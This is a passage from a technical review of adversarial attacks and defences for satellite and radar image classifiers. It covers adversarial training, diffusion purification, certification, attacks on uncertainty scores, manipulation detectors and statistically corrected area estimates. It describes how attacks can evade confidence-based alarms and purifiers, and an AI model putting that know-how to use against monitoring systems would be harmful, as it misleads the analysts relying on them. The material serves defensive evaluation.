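| Washington | 88.1% | 98.0% | 77.9% | 89.9% | 77.8% | 89.5% |
| Salinas | 87.2% | 89.4% | 86.4% | 87.7% | – | – |

On the Salinas dataset, PGD lowered AT-HARL's accuracy by less than two percentage points, but AutoAttack needed too much memory to run. The Salinas result is therefore less certain, because on Houston AutoAttack lowered accuracy 20 points further than PGD did.

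The comparison with undefended models uses six networks designed for hyperspectral images. Ordinary adversarial training raised their average accuracy under 50-step PGD across the four images from 54.6% to 63.5%, and AT-RA raised it to 76.0%. Average clean accuracy was 96.9% without adversarial training, 97.0% with ordinary adversarial training and 98.2% with AT-RA. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but it may not have done so here because each dataset is a single image, so the test pixels resemble the training pixels.

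The evidence for AT-HARL's rare-class term is weak. The term has a weight of only 0.00001, so it should hardly affect training, yet adding it alone raised accuracy under PGD attack on Houston from 34.2% to 51.0%. Part of that gain may be chance, because the published tables do not report variation between training runs. The spectral term needs careful tuning, since raising its weight from 0.005 to 0.009 lowered clean accuracy on Pavia from 97.9% to 89.1%.

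Two alternatives to ordinary adversarial training gave lower accuracy under PGD attack. Training with a single attack step takes about a third of the computation, but it lowered accuracy on Houston from 34.2% to 17.1%. A method developed for other remote sensing images, which trains on clean examples first, reached 28.8% on Pavia, compared with 75.3% for ordinary adversarial training.

### Radar targets and aerial objects

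*ARMOR* trained three radar classifiers with 10 PGD steps and tested them with 20, both at a budget of 8/255. It used images of vehicles from MSTAR and ships from FUSAR-Ship.

| Network | Vehicles, clean | Vehicles, attacked | Ships, clean | Ships, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.6% | 75.7% | 54.5% | 42.4% |
| AlexNet | 92.3% | 75.4% | 45.0% | 39.0% |
| Two-Stream | 94.8% | 83.8% | 52.1% | 41.8% |

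The network with the highest clean accuracy on vehicles was not the most robust. All three networks performed poorly on ships, for which they had only 500 training images across five classes. *ARMOR* gives no results for undefended versions, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training improved robustness or reduced clean accuracy. It does show that robust networks can be small enough for limited hardware. Compressing AlexNet from 228 MB to 12.5 MB lowered its accuracy under attack on vehicles by only 2.3 points.

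PGD training doesn't necessarily protect against physical attacks on radar. In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022), a network trained on PGD examples failed against simulated reflectors. Training on examples with simulated reflectors improved accuracy considerably, even when the attacker used a different number of them. A team therefore has to decide which attacks are plausible before choosing its training examples.

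Ci, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness*, train object detectors on attacks that disrupt an object's class, its position and the detector's confidence together. They also balance the loss across classes. They report a substantial gain in average precision under PGD attacks on the DIOR aerial images, while accuracy on clean images remained high.

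### Cleaning the image before classifying it

Cleaning, or adversarial purification, leaves the classifier unchanged. A denoising network learns to turn altered images back into their originals, while a generative network redraws the image so that it resembles clean training images. A diffusion model first adds random noise to the input x:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

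Here ε is standard normal noise, and ᾱ falls from almost 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. The noise is meant to mask the attacker's pattern, and the model then removes the noise in small steps. The noise level must be high enough to disrupt the attack but low enough to preserve details that the classifier needs.

*Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (Yu, Ghamisi and Xu, 2023) tested this on four optical image datasets with seven attacks. The table gives accuracy under the white-box CW attack and under Mixup, a transfer attack. The paper used ResNet-18 to classify scenes in UC Merced and AID, and PSPNet to map land cover in Vaihingen and Zurich.

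| Dataset | Clean images, not purified | CW, undefended | CW, purified | Mixup, undefended | Mixup, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced | 96.4% | 0.0% | 66.9% | 3.6% | 49.0% |
| AID | 96.4% | 0.0% | 57.3% | 0.1% | 34.5% |
| Vaihingen | 83.6% | 59.2% | 77.8% | 48.2% | 72.2% |
| Zurich | 75.8% | 56.6% | 67.0% | 54.9% | 53.1% |

Diffusion usually outperformed the denoising and generative networks, although one generative network did better against five of the seven attacks when tested on AID with ResNet-18. The published results for the denoising network on Zurich repeat those for Vaihingen, apparently by mistake, so they can't be used to compare it with the other methods on Zurich.

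The results don't include clean images passed through the diffusion model, so the method's effect on accuracy for unattacked images is unknown. The method also sets its noise level by testing 100 examples of each attack, which a real defender may not have. Purification worked less well on unfamiliar images. With a diffusion model trained on UC Merced, accuracy on AID under CW fell from 57.3% to 38.6%. Yu and colleagues also warn that the method is slow and can treat very bright and dark pixels unevenly.

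*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers rarely restore the original image and often weaken the attack by smoothing. In flood mapping, this smoothing could also remove a narrow flooded channel.

### Networks that use a wide area

Some hyperspectral networks label each pixel using information from a large part of the image, which is meant to reduce the influence of local changes. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, two such networks, SACNet and S³ANet, averaged 72.6% and 78.1% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack without any adversarial training, while a convolutional network called SSFCN averaged 27.3%. Adversarial training raised these averages to 77.7%, 85.6% and 36.3%, so the choice of network mattered more than the training method.

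Wide context does not always help. RCCA, another network designed to use context as a defence, averaged only 50.0% without adversarial training. It is also unclear why context should help against an attacker who can change every pixel, because a wider view gives the attacker more values to alter. The designs may be more robust, or their attention layers may only make it harder for PGD to find a useful gradient. Tests with AutoAttack and with attacks transferred from other networks would help distinguish these explanations.

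### Certifying that a label cannot change

Randomized smoothing can guarantee that no sufficiently small change will alter a label. The software makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and lets the network label them all. The most common label becomes the final answer. If the top class has a probability p under this noise, no change with an L2 size (the square root of the sum of squared changes) below

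$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the final label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal distribution. The guarantee works because a change much smaller than the noise leaves the noisy copies of the original and altered images distributed almost identically, so the vote can shift only slightly.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. An image of 64 by 64 pixels with 13 bands has 53,248 values. Changing every value by the same amount d gives an L2 size of d√53,248, or about 231d, so the certificate covers a change of up to about 0.0014 per value. An attack that changes every value by 8/255 has an L2 size of 7.2, about 23 times the certified radius. Certifying against it at the same p would require noise with σ of about 5.6, which would make an image whose values run from 0 to 1 unrecognizable.

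The certificate is more useful against changes confined to a small area. With the same radius, an attacker could change each of the 13 bands by about 0.03 in every pixel of a 3 by 3 block without altering the label.

The software has to estimate p from a sample, so it uses a cautious lower limit. To be 99.9% sure that p is at least 0.9, about 930 of 1,000 noisy copies must receive the same label. Each image therefore requires 1,000 runs of the network. Even if all 1,000 copies received the same label, the certified radius would be only 0.62.

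*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the guarantee, which works with any network architecture, and applied it to ImageNet. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models. It also describes versions that add different amounts of noise in different directions, which might suit satellite bands with different ranges. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) extends the method to pixel-by-pixel maps. Each pixel needs its own certificate, so the software has to allow for chance errors. If each certificate has 99.9% confidence, up to about four of 4,096 could be expected to fail.

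Certification seems to be largely untested on satellite data. Huang and Hu list certified defences among the advances that scene classification still needs. None of the satellite defences described above provides a certificate, so there is no good basis yet for estimating how large a radius a useful flood or forest map could achieve. A certificate also shows only that the label is stable, so a model that wrongly maps a flooded village as dry can still have a valid one.

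### How weak tests make defences look strong

Yu and colleagues computed their white-box attacks on the undefended classifiers, then purified the resulting images. An attacker who knew about the purifier would include it in the calculation. Such an adaptive attack can change the result completely.

Adaptive attacks on purifiers are difficult because the attacker must compute a gradient through many random steps. A common shortcut is to assume that purification leaves the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that this is a fair approximation for simple filters but a poor one for diffusion models, which alter even clean images. Making gradients useless in this way is called gradient masking, and a better attack may still find harmful changes.

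Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, developed attacks that calculate these gradients more directly. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, then used 200 attack steps and averaged the gradient over 20 random runs at each step. The table shows how the diffusion purifier DiffPure performed against increasingly effective attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Every attack used a budget of 8/255, and clean accuracy was about 90%.

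| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Shortcut that ignores the purifier's effect | 81.4% |
| Attack used by DiffPure's developers | 71.3% |
| Attack from Lee and Kim | 51.1% |
| Attack from Li and colleagues | 45.8% |

Other defences did worse. Lee and Kim reduced the accuracy of one from 47% to zero. Another, SODEF, appeared to raise accuracy from 53.7% to 57.8%, but with exact gradients its accuracy was 49.3%, lower than the undefended classifier's.

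How well diffusion purifiers work also depends on the type of perturbation. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard purifiers fell to 0.0% against smooth, low-frequency perturbations designed to survive denoising. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that these defences work mainly because their randomness keeps the attacker from finding an effective direction, and that they remove little of the perturbation.

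Good tests can be slow. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a diffusion purifier at a rate of about 16 images a day on one A100, a powerful graphics processor. At that rate, 512 images would take 32 days. The computing time explains why papers use weaker attacks, but the results are still less reliable.

Overlapping training and test pixels can also inflate the results. If a team trains on a random tenth of a hyperspectral image, a 32 by 32 pixel window around a test pixel contains about 100 training pixels, so the network may recognise the place even after an attack.

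### Checks to demand from a defence

Anyone judging a defence should ask for these results:

- **Accuracy on clean and attacked images, with and without the defence.** The budget and the attacker's knowledge should be the same in both cases.
- **An attack on the complete system.** It should include any purifier, and average the gradients if the defence is random.
- **More attack steps.** *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers for vision-language models, extends its adaptive attack from 60 to 180 steps to check that it has converged.
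- **Larger budgets.** Accuracy should never rise as the budget grows, and it should approach zero when the attacker can change the image almost without limit. If it doesn't, the gradients are probably masked.
- **Several kinds of attack, scored on the worst result for each image.** If three attacks each fool the model on a different 20% of images, accuracy is 80% against each attack but only 40% against an attacker who can choose among them. AutoAttack alone is not enough, since it left DiffPure at 63.6% in Lee and Kim's tests while PGD with averaged gradients left it at 46.8%.
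- **Attacks transferred from another model.** If they do more harm than the white-box attack, the white-box attack is probably too weak. The purified UC Merced images show this warning sign, with 49.0% accuracy under Mixup and 66.9% under CW.
- **Test images from separate places, and results from repeated training runs.**

### Whether robustness to attack helps with cloud and noise

There is a good argument that adversarial training should help with mild sensor noise. If a model withstands the worst change within a given budget, it will also withstand random changes within it. Sentinel-2's specification allows a signal-to-noise ratio as low as 72 in the 10 m and 20 m bands. At a pixel value of 0.3, that ratio means noise with a standard deviation of about 0.004, and nearly all of that noise lies well within a budget of 0.031.

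In randomized smoothing, a network that labels noisy copies of an image consistently can be certified against small attacks. The certificate allows a change of only about 0.0014 per value, which is too small to cover even mild random noise. In practice, the smoothed model should tolerate much more random noise than that, because it has already labelled copies with far stronger noise.

Cloud changes an image much more. If it covers 5% of a 13-band image of 64 by 64 pixels and raises the affected values by 0.4, the change has an L2 size of about 21, or 64 times the certified radius in the example. Each affected value also changes by about 13 times the usual training budget. Neither method offers any assurance against changes this large.

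Experiments also suggest that adversarial training often makes a model robust only to the kinds of change it was trained on, as in the 2020 study of everyday photographs. The radar network trained on PGD attacks failed against reflectors, and Li and colleagues describe adversarial training as brittle against unfamiliar attacks. Training on several kinds of change together may help more. AT-RA did this and improved accuracy on both clean and attacked data, but its tests did not include cloud.

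Zhang and colleagues write that adversarial training reduces the effects of sensor noise, changes in illumination and geometric distortion, but their main experiments test only clean and attacked images. A team that needs protection from both attacks and bad weather should therefore test for each separately, using the same model and the same labelled scenes. If adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean or cloudy images, routine maps will be less accurate even if nobody attacks the system.

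## Whether uncertainty scores and detectors reveal a manipulated image

An attack that changes a model's answer might also make the model less certain. An analyst could then use the team's existing uncertainty layer to spot a suspicious image and withdraw it before anyone acts on the map.

### The case for uncertainty as an alarm

An attack often makes an image unlike anything in the training data, and separately trained networks may make different errors on such images. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) strengthens this effect by training the networks to agree on clean images and disagree on randomly altered ones. The system rejects an image when the disagreement exceeds a threshold.

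In the closest test on Earth observation data, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024, *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*) trained three Bayesian networks on the MSTAR radar images of vehicles. These networks learn a distribution for each parameter instead of a fixed value. The attack adds up to three reflectors to a vehicle, and adding all three cut one classifier's accuracy from 97.3% to 8.0%. However, the networks' uncertainty usually rose, measured as the mutual information between the predicted class and the parameters and estimated from repeated predictions. A threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of clean images caught 66 to 86% of the altered ones, and allowing 20% false alarms raised this to 81 to 92%. A map of the most influential pixels also located 69 to 94% of the added reflectors, which would show an analyst where to look.

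These rates probably overstate the method's performance, because Ye and colleagues chose the threshold using examples of the attack, and the attack aimed only to change the label. An attacker who knows about the detector can also aim for low uncertainty. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) describe such a case with small photographs in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*. A detector based on the variance of Monte Carlo dropout caught 96% of adversarial examples with a 1% false alarm rate. A later attack that also reduced the variance evaded it 98% of the time, although it needed unusually large changes to the image.

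Some attacks leave uncertainty low even though they weren't designed to. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2024) notes that earlier attacks made remote sensing classifiers give wrong labels with high confidence. In radar object detection, *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) reports some detections with very low confidence, but also many spurious detections and missed objects. A missed object has no confidence score, so a confidence threshold can't flag it.

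### Attacks on the confidence that leave the label alone

An attacker can also damage the uncertainty scores without changing a single label. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, lower the confidence of correct answers and raise that of wrong ones:

$$x^{*} = x - s\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x c(x)\big)$$

Here c is the confidence, and s is +1 if the label is right and −1 if it is wrong. If the step would change the label, the software halves ε and tries again. Suppose a flood model correctly labels one image patch "water" with a confidence of 0.95 and wrongly labels another "dry" with 0.55. After the attack, the confidences might be 0.60 and 0.99. An analyst who reviews everything below 0.9 would then check the correct label and accept the wrong one.

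After small changes to ImageNet photographs, one network kept its accuracy of 77.67%, but almost all of the 20% of answers with the highest confidence were wrong. When only the most confident answers are kept, the error rate averaged over all retention levels rose from 6.9% to 55.3%, close to the 55.8% that the worst possible confidence ranking would give at that accuracy. The average change per pixel value was only about 0.0026, a twelfth of the commonly used limit of 8/255.

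The attacker needs to know which answers are wrong, but can make a good guess using another accurate model. The attack also worked without access to the network's parameters, but less well. With ten substitute networks and a larger budget, it raised the same average error rate to 30.1%.

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) attacked a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 100 classes. Their strongest attack raised the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.052 to 0.606 and left its accuracy at 88.1%. It typically needed about 40 queries to the model per image. They also tested whether three standard detectors could identify the attacks. The table gives the detectors' AUROC for attacks made without access to the model's parameters, where 50% is equivalent to guessing.

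| What the detector examines | Ordinary attack | Attack that lowers confidence | Attack that raises confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local spread of the features | 90.1% | 54.2% | 63.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance of the features | 99.8% | 90.2% | 78.1% |
| Frequency spectrum | 100% | 70.5% | 52.3% |

The detectors did better against white-box attacks that raised confidence, with an AUROC of at least 88.7%. But the usual argument that an attack must noticeably change the features is weaker when the attack doesn't have to change the label.

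Lowering a model's confidence took fewer queries than raising it, and it can add to analysts' workload. If the model in the SHRUG-FM flood test accepted 50% of patches, analysts would have roughly 80 hours of declined patches to review. An attacker who made the accepted patches look equally doubtful would double the review time.

Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resilient than a single network, while Ledda and colleagues found them the least robust method they tested. Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles mainly with dropout, and their attack took 150 steps instead of one. The two results could both hold if ensembles are more robust than a single network but less robust than dropout. Neither paper suggests that agreement between an ensemble's networks is reliable evidence that an image has not been manipulated.

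Ledda and colleagues designed a segmentation attack that is more worrying for maps. It shifts every pixel's prediction towards the most common class, which removes objects and the uncertain edges between them. In their examples, it lowered both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty scores across photographs. On a flood image where most pixels are dry, the same attack would push the model towards a uniformly dry map with low uncertainty.

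Adversarial training may limit the damage. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) argue from theory and tests in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* that it narrows the range of uncertainty an attacker can reach, but Galil and El-Yaniv saw no significant protection from it. Adversarially trained models tend to be less confident even before an attack, so their scores may lie closer together, and even a small shift could then reorder them. In that case, a narrower range would not help much with selective prediction.

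All these attacks on confidence were tested on everyday photographs, in work published before 2025. There seem to be no comparable tests on satellite maps, so a team that relies on an uncertainty threshold for security would need to run its own.

### Conformal sets under attack

Conformal prediction loses its coverage guarantee under attack because the manipulated image is not exchangeable with the clean calibration images. The attacker can push the true label's score just past the threshold, so the prediction set leaves that label out. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) shows coverage failing in this way.

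Robust versions raise the threshold by the most that an attacker within a stated budget could move the score. Calculating that limit for a deep network is hard, so many methods borrow from randomized smoothing. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) sets out the basic form:

$$\tilde S(x,y) = \Phi^{-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[S(x+\delta,\,y)\big]\Big), \qquad \tau_{\text{robust}} = \tau + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}$$

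S is an ordinary score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the class probability, and δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Altering an image by ε in L2 norm changes the smoothed score by at most ε/σ. If the threshold is raised by that amount, the prediction sets for altered images still reach the target coverage.

The drawback is larger prediction sets. Suppose a ten-class model's average probabilities for a scene under noise with σ = 0.25 are 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, and the cut-off calibrated on clean images is 0.21. The scene has 64 by 64 pixels and 13 bands.

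| Budget (L2) | Equal change to every value | Probability needed | Classes in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 0.0005 | 0.096 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.0011 | 0.035 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.0022 | 0.0025 | 10 |

The prediction set already includes every class at a budget of 0.5, and the common limit of 8/255 per value allows a change about 14 times as large.

Estimating the average score also takes computation, and allowing for sampling error makes the prediction sets even larger. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) used 1,024 noisy copies of each image, and an earlier method it tested sometimes returned sets containing every class. Its own methods also work when an attack is limited in how much it can change each pixel value, but the CIFAR-10 test allowed changes of only 0.001, about a thirtieth of the limit usually used in adversarial training. *One Sample is Enough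 to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* describes a method that needs only one noisy copy per image.

*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) extends the guarantee to tampered calibration data, which matters when reference labels come from many contributors. The guarantee protects only against attacks that lower coverage, so an attacker could still make the prediction sets too large to be useful.

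### Detectors for edited and generated satellite images

A separate network can check images for manipulation directly. *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery* (Zaveri and Maiya, 2026) compares 20 architectures, including ordinary vision networks, models pretrained on satellite data and vision-language models. The detectors had to distinguish authentic images from those with generated content, small changes to pixel values or adversarial patches. The benchmark's classes were balanced in size.

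Across the architectures, the main failure was confusing authentic images with images whose pixel values had been changed slightly. When training and test images matched, generated content and patches were generally easier to recognise. This is plausible because attackers design small perturbations to be hard to see, while a patch has to stand out to the network. *The promises and perils of adversarial camouflage*, Van Etten's preliminary work on overhead images, also found that patches were easy to detect even when they might fool an object detector.

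The detectors had trouble with unfamiliar variants of a manipulation and with images from other sources. Zaveri and Maiya therefore warn that a strong benchmark score does not mean a detector will screen images reliably in practice. A buyer should ask for results on manipulation methods and sensors that the developers did not use in training.

Zaveri and Maiya also compared a single detector for all three kinds of manipulation with specialised ones, and described strengths and limitations of both. A single detector can identify the kind of manipulation, which helps an analyst decide what to check. Specialised detectors can each target one kind of trace, but their false alarms add up. Three independent detectors that each flag 1% of clean images would together flag about 3%.

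Older work on detecting generated images had moderate success. *DeepSatellite* (Sun) reports that four detectors were about 85% accurate on 50,000 images from Google Earth, Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8, compared with about 65% for people. *Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, 2025) used more than 130,000 real and generated images and found that transformers were significantly better than convolutional networks at this task.

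Detectors built for ordinary photographs are poorly suited to satellite images. According to *SFNet* (2025), correcting a satellite image for terrain leaves distortions and shadows that resemble traces of forgery, and blur and noise are common in genuine images taken from far away. In *NeXT-IMDL* (2025), leading detectors failed to generalise to a broader range of AI edits even on ordinary photographs.

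A label for the whole image is also of limited use when an edit covers a few dozen pixels. The trade site Geoawesome argues that analysts often need to know where an image was changed more than they need a label for it. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (Arndt, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) provides masks of the altered areas for this purpose. The prototype dataset has only 60 images, 30 of them manipulated, which is too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Even a detector that flagged none of the 30 authentic images could have an underlying false alarm rate of nearly 10%.

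### Why most alarms would be false

Balanced benchmarks contain a far higher proportion of manipulated images than an agency is likely to receive. *Satellite image manipulation detection in generative AI* (Chapman, Tewkesbury and colleagues, 2024) describes such manipulation as not yet widespread but likely to become so. If one image in 10,000 is manipulated, and a detector catches 95% of manipulations and wrongly flags 1% of clean images, about 99% of the images it flags will be clean.

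Out of a million images, 100 are manipulated and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%$$

or fewer than 1 in 100. On a benchmark with equal numbers of clean and manipulated images, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be right. For half the alarms to be right at the lower rate of manipulation, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean image in 10,500. The radar alarm that Ye and colleagues tested, with 10% false alarms, would be right less than once in 1,000 alarms.

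Screening works better where manipulation is more common. If one in 100 photographs sent with insurance claims were altered, about 49% of the detector's alarms would be correct. But the 95% detection rate applies only to manipulations like those in the test, and an attacker who can query the detector may keep editing an image until it no longer triggers an alarm.

### What a second source can establish

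A detector can only measure how closely an image resembles known manipulations. A good enough forgery looks like a genuine image of a different scene, so telling the two apart requires information from outside the image file.

A valid digital signature from the space agency shows that nobody has changed the file since it was signed. For a reseller's mosaic, a team can fetch the signed or checksummed source scenes and rebuild the part in question. Neither check can detect a pattern on the ground, because the satellite recorded it accurately.

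A second sensor can help reveal both kinds of attack. Someone who erases a flood from an optical file would also have to alter the same day's radar image to hide the edit, and a printed pattern that hides an aircraft from an optical detector may not hide its radar echo. A separate model should process each image, since altered optical bands can mislead a model that combines the two. Wind, flooded trees or a few hours between overpasses can also make the two results disagree, so disagreement doesn't prove manipulation.

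Comparing an image with one from another date works well for lasting changes. A forest clearing should still be visible in the next cloud-free image, but a flood may have drained within five days. The second image also has to come through a different supplier, because otherwise whoever altered one file could have altered both.

These checks can reduce the false alarms to a manageable number. If a second check also catches 95% of manipulations and wrongly flags 1% of clean images, and its errors are independent of the detector's, both will flag about 90 manipulated and 100 clean images out of the million. Analysts would have about 190 images to examine instead of 10,094, and nearly half of them would be manipulated.

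## Using uncertain maps for area estimates, alerts and decisions

Few people act on a single pixel. A ministry reports how many hectares of forest a country lost, and a relief agency decides which villages to visit. An uncertainty layer helps with both, but it doesn't directly give the error in a total area or the threshold for acting.

### Why pixel errors do not average out

Suppose each pixel's prediction has an error with a standard deviation σ, and any two errors have a correlation ρ. The standard error of the average over n pixels is

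$$\mathrm{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

With 10,000 pixels and σ = 0.3, independent errors give a standard error of 0.003. If every pair of pixel errors has a correlation of only 0.1, the standard error is about 0.095, the same as for ten independent pixels. For a flooded area mapped over 100 ha, this raises the standard error from 0.3 ha to about 9.5 ha.

Adding more pixels barely reduces the standard error. With a million pixels and the same correlation, it is still 0.095, because it can't fall below σ√ρ. Real correlations usually weaken with distance, so errors over a large region cancel better than this. But a wrong haze estimate or an unfamiliar forest type can shift the estimates for thousands of pixels in the same direction, and the uncertainty layer doesn't show which pixels share an error.

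Counting the pixels in each class can also give the wrong area. If 1,000 pixels each have a flood probability of 0.3, a map that shows the more probable class marks none of them as flooded, although about 300 are expected to be flooded. Adding up the probabilities gives the right total on average, but only if they are calibrated for the region and the image.

A model that produces whole alternative maps, such as a stochastic segmentation network, can give a better estimate of the uncertainty in a total. The user computes the total for each map and measures how much the totals vary. This spread reflects the correlations the model has learned, but not any error that all the maps share, such as a 2% overestimate of biomass everywhere. Finding a shared error requires reference labels.

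### Correcting a map with a reference sample

Survey statisticians solved much of this problem before neural networks existed. Their method is to pick random locations in each mapped class, establish what is really there, and use the results to correct the map's total. *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2013) sets out this approach for land change, and *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025) gives the current guidance from the international committee of satellite operators.

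Suppose a map shows forest loss on 5% of a region. Reference labels show that 80% of the mapped loss is real, and that 3% of the remaining land also lost forest.

| Mapped as | Share of region | Really lost forest | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest loss | 5% | 80% | 4.00% |
| No loss | 95% | 3% | 2.85% |

The corrected estimate is 6.85%, so counting pixels would have missed more than a quarter of the loss. Even a low rate of missed loss matters here because it applies to nearly the whole region.

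The sample also gives the error of the estimate. If class k covers a share W of the region, and a share p of its n reference points show loss, then

$$\hat A = \sum_k W_k\, p_k, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_k W_k^2\,\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}}$$

With 200 points in the area mapped as loss and 800 in the area mapped as unchanged, the standard error is 0.59 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 5.7% to 8.0%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the area mapped as unchanged. In a region of a million hectares, each of those 800 points represents about 1,190 ha, so a few mistaken labels there can noticeably change the total.

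Dividing the land differently can narrow the interval without adding sample points. Missed clearings often lie next to mapped ones, so it helps to sample a buffer zone around the mapped loss more densely. If the buffer covers 10% of the region and contains 2.5 of the 2.85 percentage points of missed loss, splitting the 800 sample points equally between the buffer and the remaining land would reduce the standard error to 0.38 percentage points.

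### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) applies the same idea to any model output. It takes the average prediction over the whole map and subtracts the average error at a small random sample of labelled points:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat Y'_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat Y_i - Y_i\big), \qquad \mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y - Y)}{n}}$$

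Here Ŷ′ are the N map predictions, and Ŷ and Y are the predictions and true values at the n labelled points. In the forest example, false alarms cover 1% of the region and missed loss covers 2.85%. The map's average error is therefore −1.85 percentage points, and subtracting it from the mapped 5% gives 6.85% again.

For biomass, suppose the map averages 150 t/ha and overestimates by an average of 12 t/ha at 400 random plots. The corrected average is 138 t/ha. If the map's errors have a standard deviation of 60 t/ha, the standard error is 3 t/ha. If biomass itself varies between plots with a standard deviation of 100 t/ha, the plots alone would give a standard error of 5 t/ha. Using the map therefore improves precision as much as adding about 700 plots would. The total of real and added plots, about 1,100, is called the effective sample size.

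A bad map could make the interval wider than it would be with the plots alone. PPI software therefore multiplies the predictions by a weight λ, estimated from the data. This weight falls towards zero when the map carries no useful information.

Lu, Bates and Wang (2024), in *Quantifying uncertainty in area and regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, first tested these methods in a simulation. They treated a crop map of Iowa as the truth, with maize at 35% of sampled locations, and added various kinds of error to copies of it. One altered map was 86% accurate, but counting its pixels gave only 21% maize. PPI corrected the bias with 100 labelled points. When the errors were random, using PPI with a 96% accurate map was equivalent to having nearly six times as many labels, but with a 73% accurate map it was equivalent to having only 1.2 times as many.

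They then estimated deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon from 2000 to 2015, using 4.4 billion map pixels and 1,386 reference points. All the methods gave estimates between 5 and 6%.

| Method | Effective sample size, relative to labels alone |
|---|---|
| PPI | 1.8 times |
| Correcting each mapped class after random sampling | 1.9 times |
| Sampling by forest-change zones, with or without PPI | about 2.4 times |

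PPI is therefore no better than the older methods for estimating areas. Lu and colleagues show mathematically that, when the map is large, it gives nearly the same interval as correcting each mapped class. Its advantage is that a team can choose the map after collecting its labels, and can use the same labels for questions the sampling zones were not designed for.

One such question is how deforestation relates to terrain. The uncorrected Amazon map gave about the right total area but showed almost no relationship between deforestation and slope. The corrected estimates showed clearly less deforestation on steeper land. A map with an accurate total can still be unreliable for studying causes, because its errors may depend on the factor being studied.

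*Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (Lu, Kluger and colleagues, 2024), a later version that focuses on such relationships, reports effective sample sizes of up to 17 times the number of labels. In the earlier version, the gains for relationships ranged from 1.1 to 3.6 times.

### What the guarantee covers

None of these estimates relies on the model's confidence. An overconfident model, a mangrove delta missing from the training data or heavy cloud can make the map worse, which widens the interval, but the correction remains right on average. Shirota (2026) notes in *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* that the correction is unbiased even when pixel errors are spatially correlated, provided the chance of selecting each location is known. This is because the randomness comes from the choice of locations rather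 than the map's errors.

The same reasoning gives some protection against a manipulated map, as long as the reference labels come from a separate source. An attacker who knew the reference locations could defeat this protection by leaving the map correct there and changing it everywhere else. A team worried about manipulation should finalize the map before drawing the sample. This also prevents the more ordinary mistake of correcting a map with the labels used to train it.

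The guarantee depends on random selection. Suppose missed loss is 1% in the half of the region near roads and 5% in the remote half. A crew that visits only places near roads would estimate total loss at 4.95% instead of 6.85%, with a misleadingly narrow interval. Shirota studies corrections for cases where some locations were more likely to be labeled than others, but the exact probabilities are unknown. These corrections can work under certain conditions, but they can also leave an error that the reported standard error doesn't include.

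Lu and colleagues list two more limits. The methods work only where someone can collect reference data, and they treat the reference labels as correct. In a flood, a relief agency also doesn't have time to label a random sample on the first day, so the corrected area is more useful for the damage report than for the rescue.

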